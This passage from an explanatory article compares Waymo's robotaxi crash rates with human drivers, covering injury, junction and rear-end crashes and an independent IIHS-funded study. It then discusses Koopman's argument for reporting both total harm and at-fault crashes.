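Injury crashes are common enough to give firmer results. Waymo's own analysis through June 2026, which counted crashes regardless of fault, found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
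|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| **All types, including others** | **about 1,023** | **about 182** | **82%** |

When two drivers collide at a junction, usually one of them is mainly at fault, so human drivers cause only about half of the junction crashes they are in. A fleet that never caused a crash, but was no better than human drivers at avoiding other people's mistakes, would still have about half as many junction crashes as human drivers. Waymo had 4% as many. Unless the human benchmark is badly wrong, its cars must also have avoided most of the junction crashes that other drivers would have caused. Waymo had about half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, which is roughly what would happen if its cars almost never ran into anyone but were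 no better than human drivers at avoiding being hit.

In calculating the 82% reduction, Waymo raised the figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Many of Waymo's cars are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Counting crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle largely avoids this problem, because the count does not depend on anyone being injured. Waymo's reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

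Waymo doesn't count crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. Its count therefore excludes the crash in which the pickup fell off the bridge near its stopped car on US 101. This makes little difference to the overall rate, since Understanding AI found only two such crashes among 78 serious ones. But even a count that ignores fault can miss harm that a badly stopped vehicle helped to cause.

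The study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check because Waymo did not conduct it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supported the work. The researchers read descriptions of 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate of these police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its rate of those that injured someone was 81% lower. Waymo's rate was lower in every city except Austin, where it had only two crashes.

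Their judgements about the main contributor can be used to estimate how this result would change if each crash were counted only against its main contributor. They did not make the same judgement for human drivers, so the table is based on the assumption that human drivers were the main contributor in half of their crashes.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate is lower by |
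|---|---|---|---|
| Was or may have been the main contributor | 0.20 | about 2.0 | about 90% |
| Was not the main contributor | 1.08 | about 2.0 | about 47% |
| **All crashes** | **1.28** | **4.06** | **68%** |

Counting only at-fault crashes would remove 54 of Waymo's 64 crashes and raise the reduction from 68% to about 90%. This makes Waymo's record look better, but it doesn't hide a bad one, because the removed crashes were also less common than among human drivers.

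### Why the record does not settle the argument about rules

Koopman describes a vehicle that is never to blame but has twice as many crashes. Such a vehicle is possible, but Waymo's figures show that a fleet can seldom be at fault without crashing more often in ways that are not counted against it.

The figures are much weaker evidence for building a planner around fault, because they do not show what Waymo's planner was designed to minimise. A planner designed to minimise all injuries would deliberately avoid crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes, but one designed to minimise only at-fault crashes would also avoid some of these incidentally. Both would also benefit from sensors that cover every direction and from the absence of drunk or tired driving. Waymo tests how well its software responds to conflicts that others start, which suggests that the company cares about more than fault.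 Neither analysis compares vehicles that follow RSS with vehicles that do not.

A fleet can also have a good average despite crashes that its vehicles should have avoided. Nobody has replayed the 54 crashes in which the Waymo was not the main contributor to find out how many a careful driver would have prevented. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo similarly uses its figures to check the safety case it makes before releasing its software, not to replace that case.

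The results also do not apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's vehicles were, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of 41 driverless crashes, or 22%, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Reporting both

Koopman proposes that the public should see both harm per mile regardless of fault and crashes for which the vehicle was to blame. If the public could see only one measure, Koopman would choose deaths per mile. Comparing the two would help show whether robotaxis were making roads safer or just shifting blame to human drivers. For example, if a company's at-fault crashes halved while its total stayed the same, its other crashes must have increased, which neither measure would show alone. The company might have moved to busier streets, or its cars might have begun to brake in ways that other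 drivers did not expect.

Koopman would accept blame as a measure only if its supporters had an objective method with transparent review, funding that did not bias the results, and a way to handle shared blame, unfinished court cases and settlements. They would also have to reward defensive driving.

Koopman argues in a later essay that total harm can also mislead. In the essay's example, automated vehicles cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every remaining victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding vehicle that has run a red light. By total deaths alone, this would be a great success. Koopman therefore wants fleets to meet several minimum requirements, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. A fleet should do no more harm than human drivers, should not shift risk onto a particular group such as pedestrians, and should avoid crashes as well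 as a competent professional driver would. The last requirement makes blame "beside the point", because a vehicle that breaks the rules and crashes has also failed to avoid an avoidable crash.

Teoh and colleagues' work suggests that outsiders could produce both measures. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgement, and they discussed cases where they did not. But they had to rely on the companies' own descriptions, nearly all partly blacked out, and they consider the method unsustainable as the number of crash reports grows. They want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, which would let outsiders calculate both rates for Waymo's competitors too.
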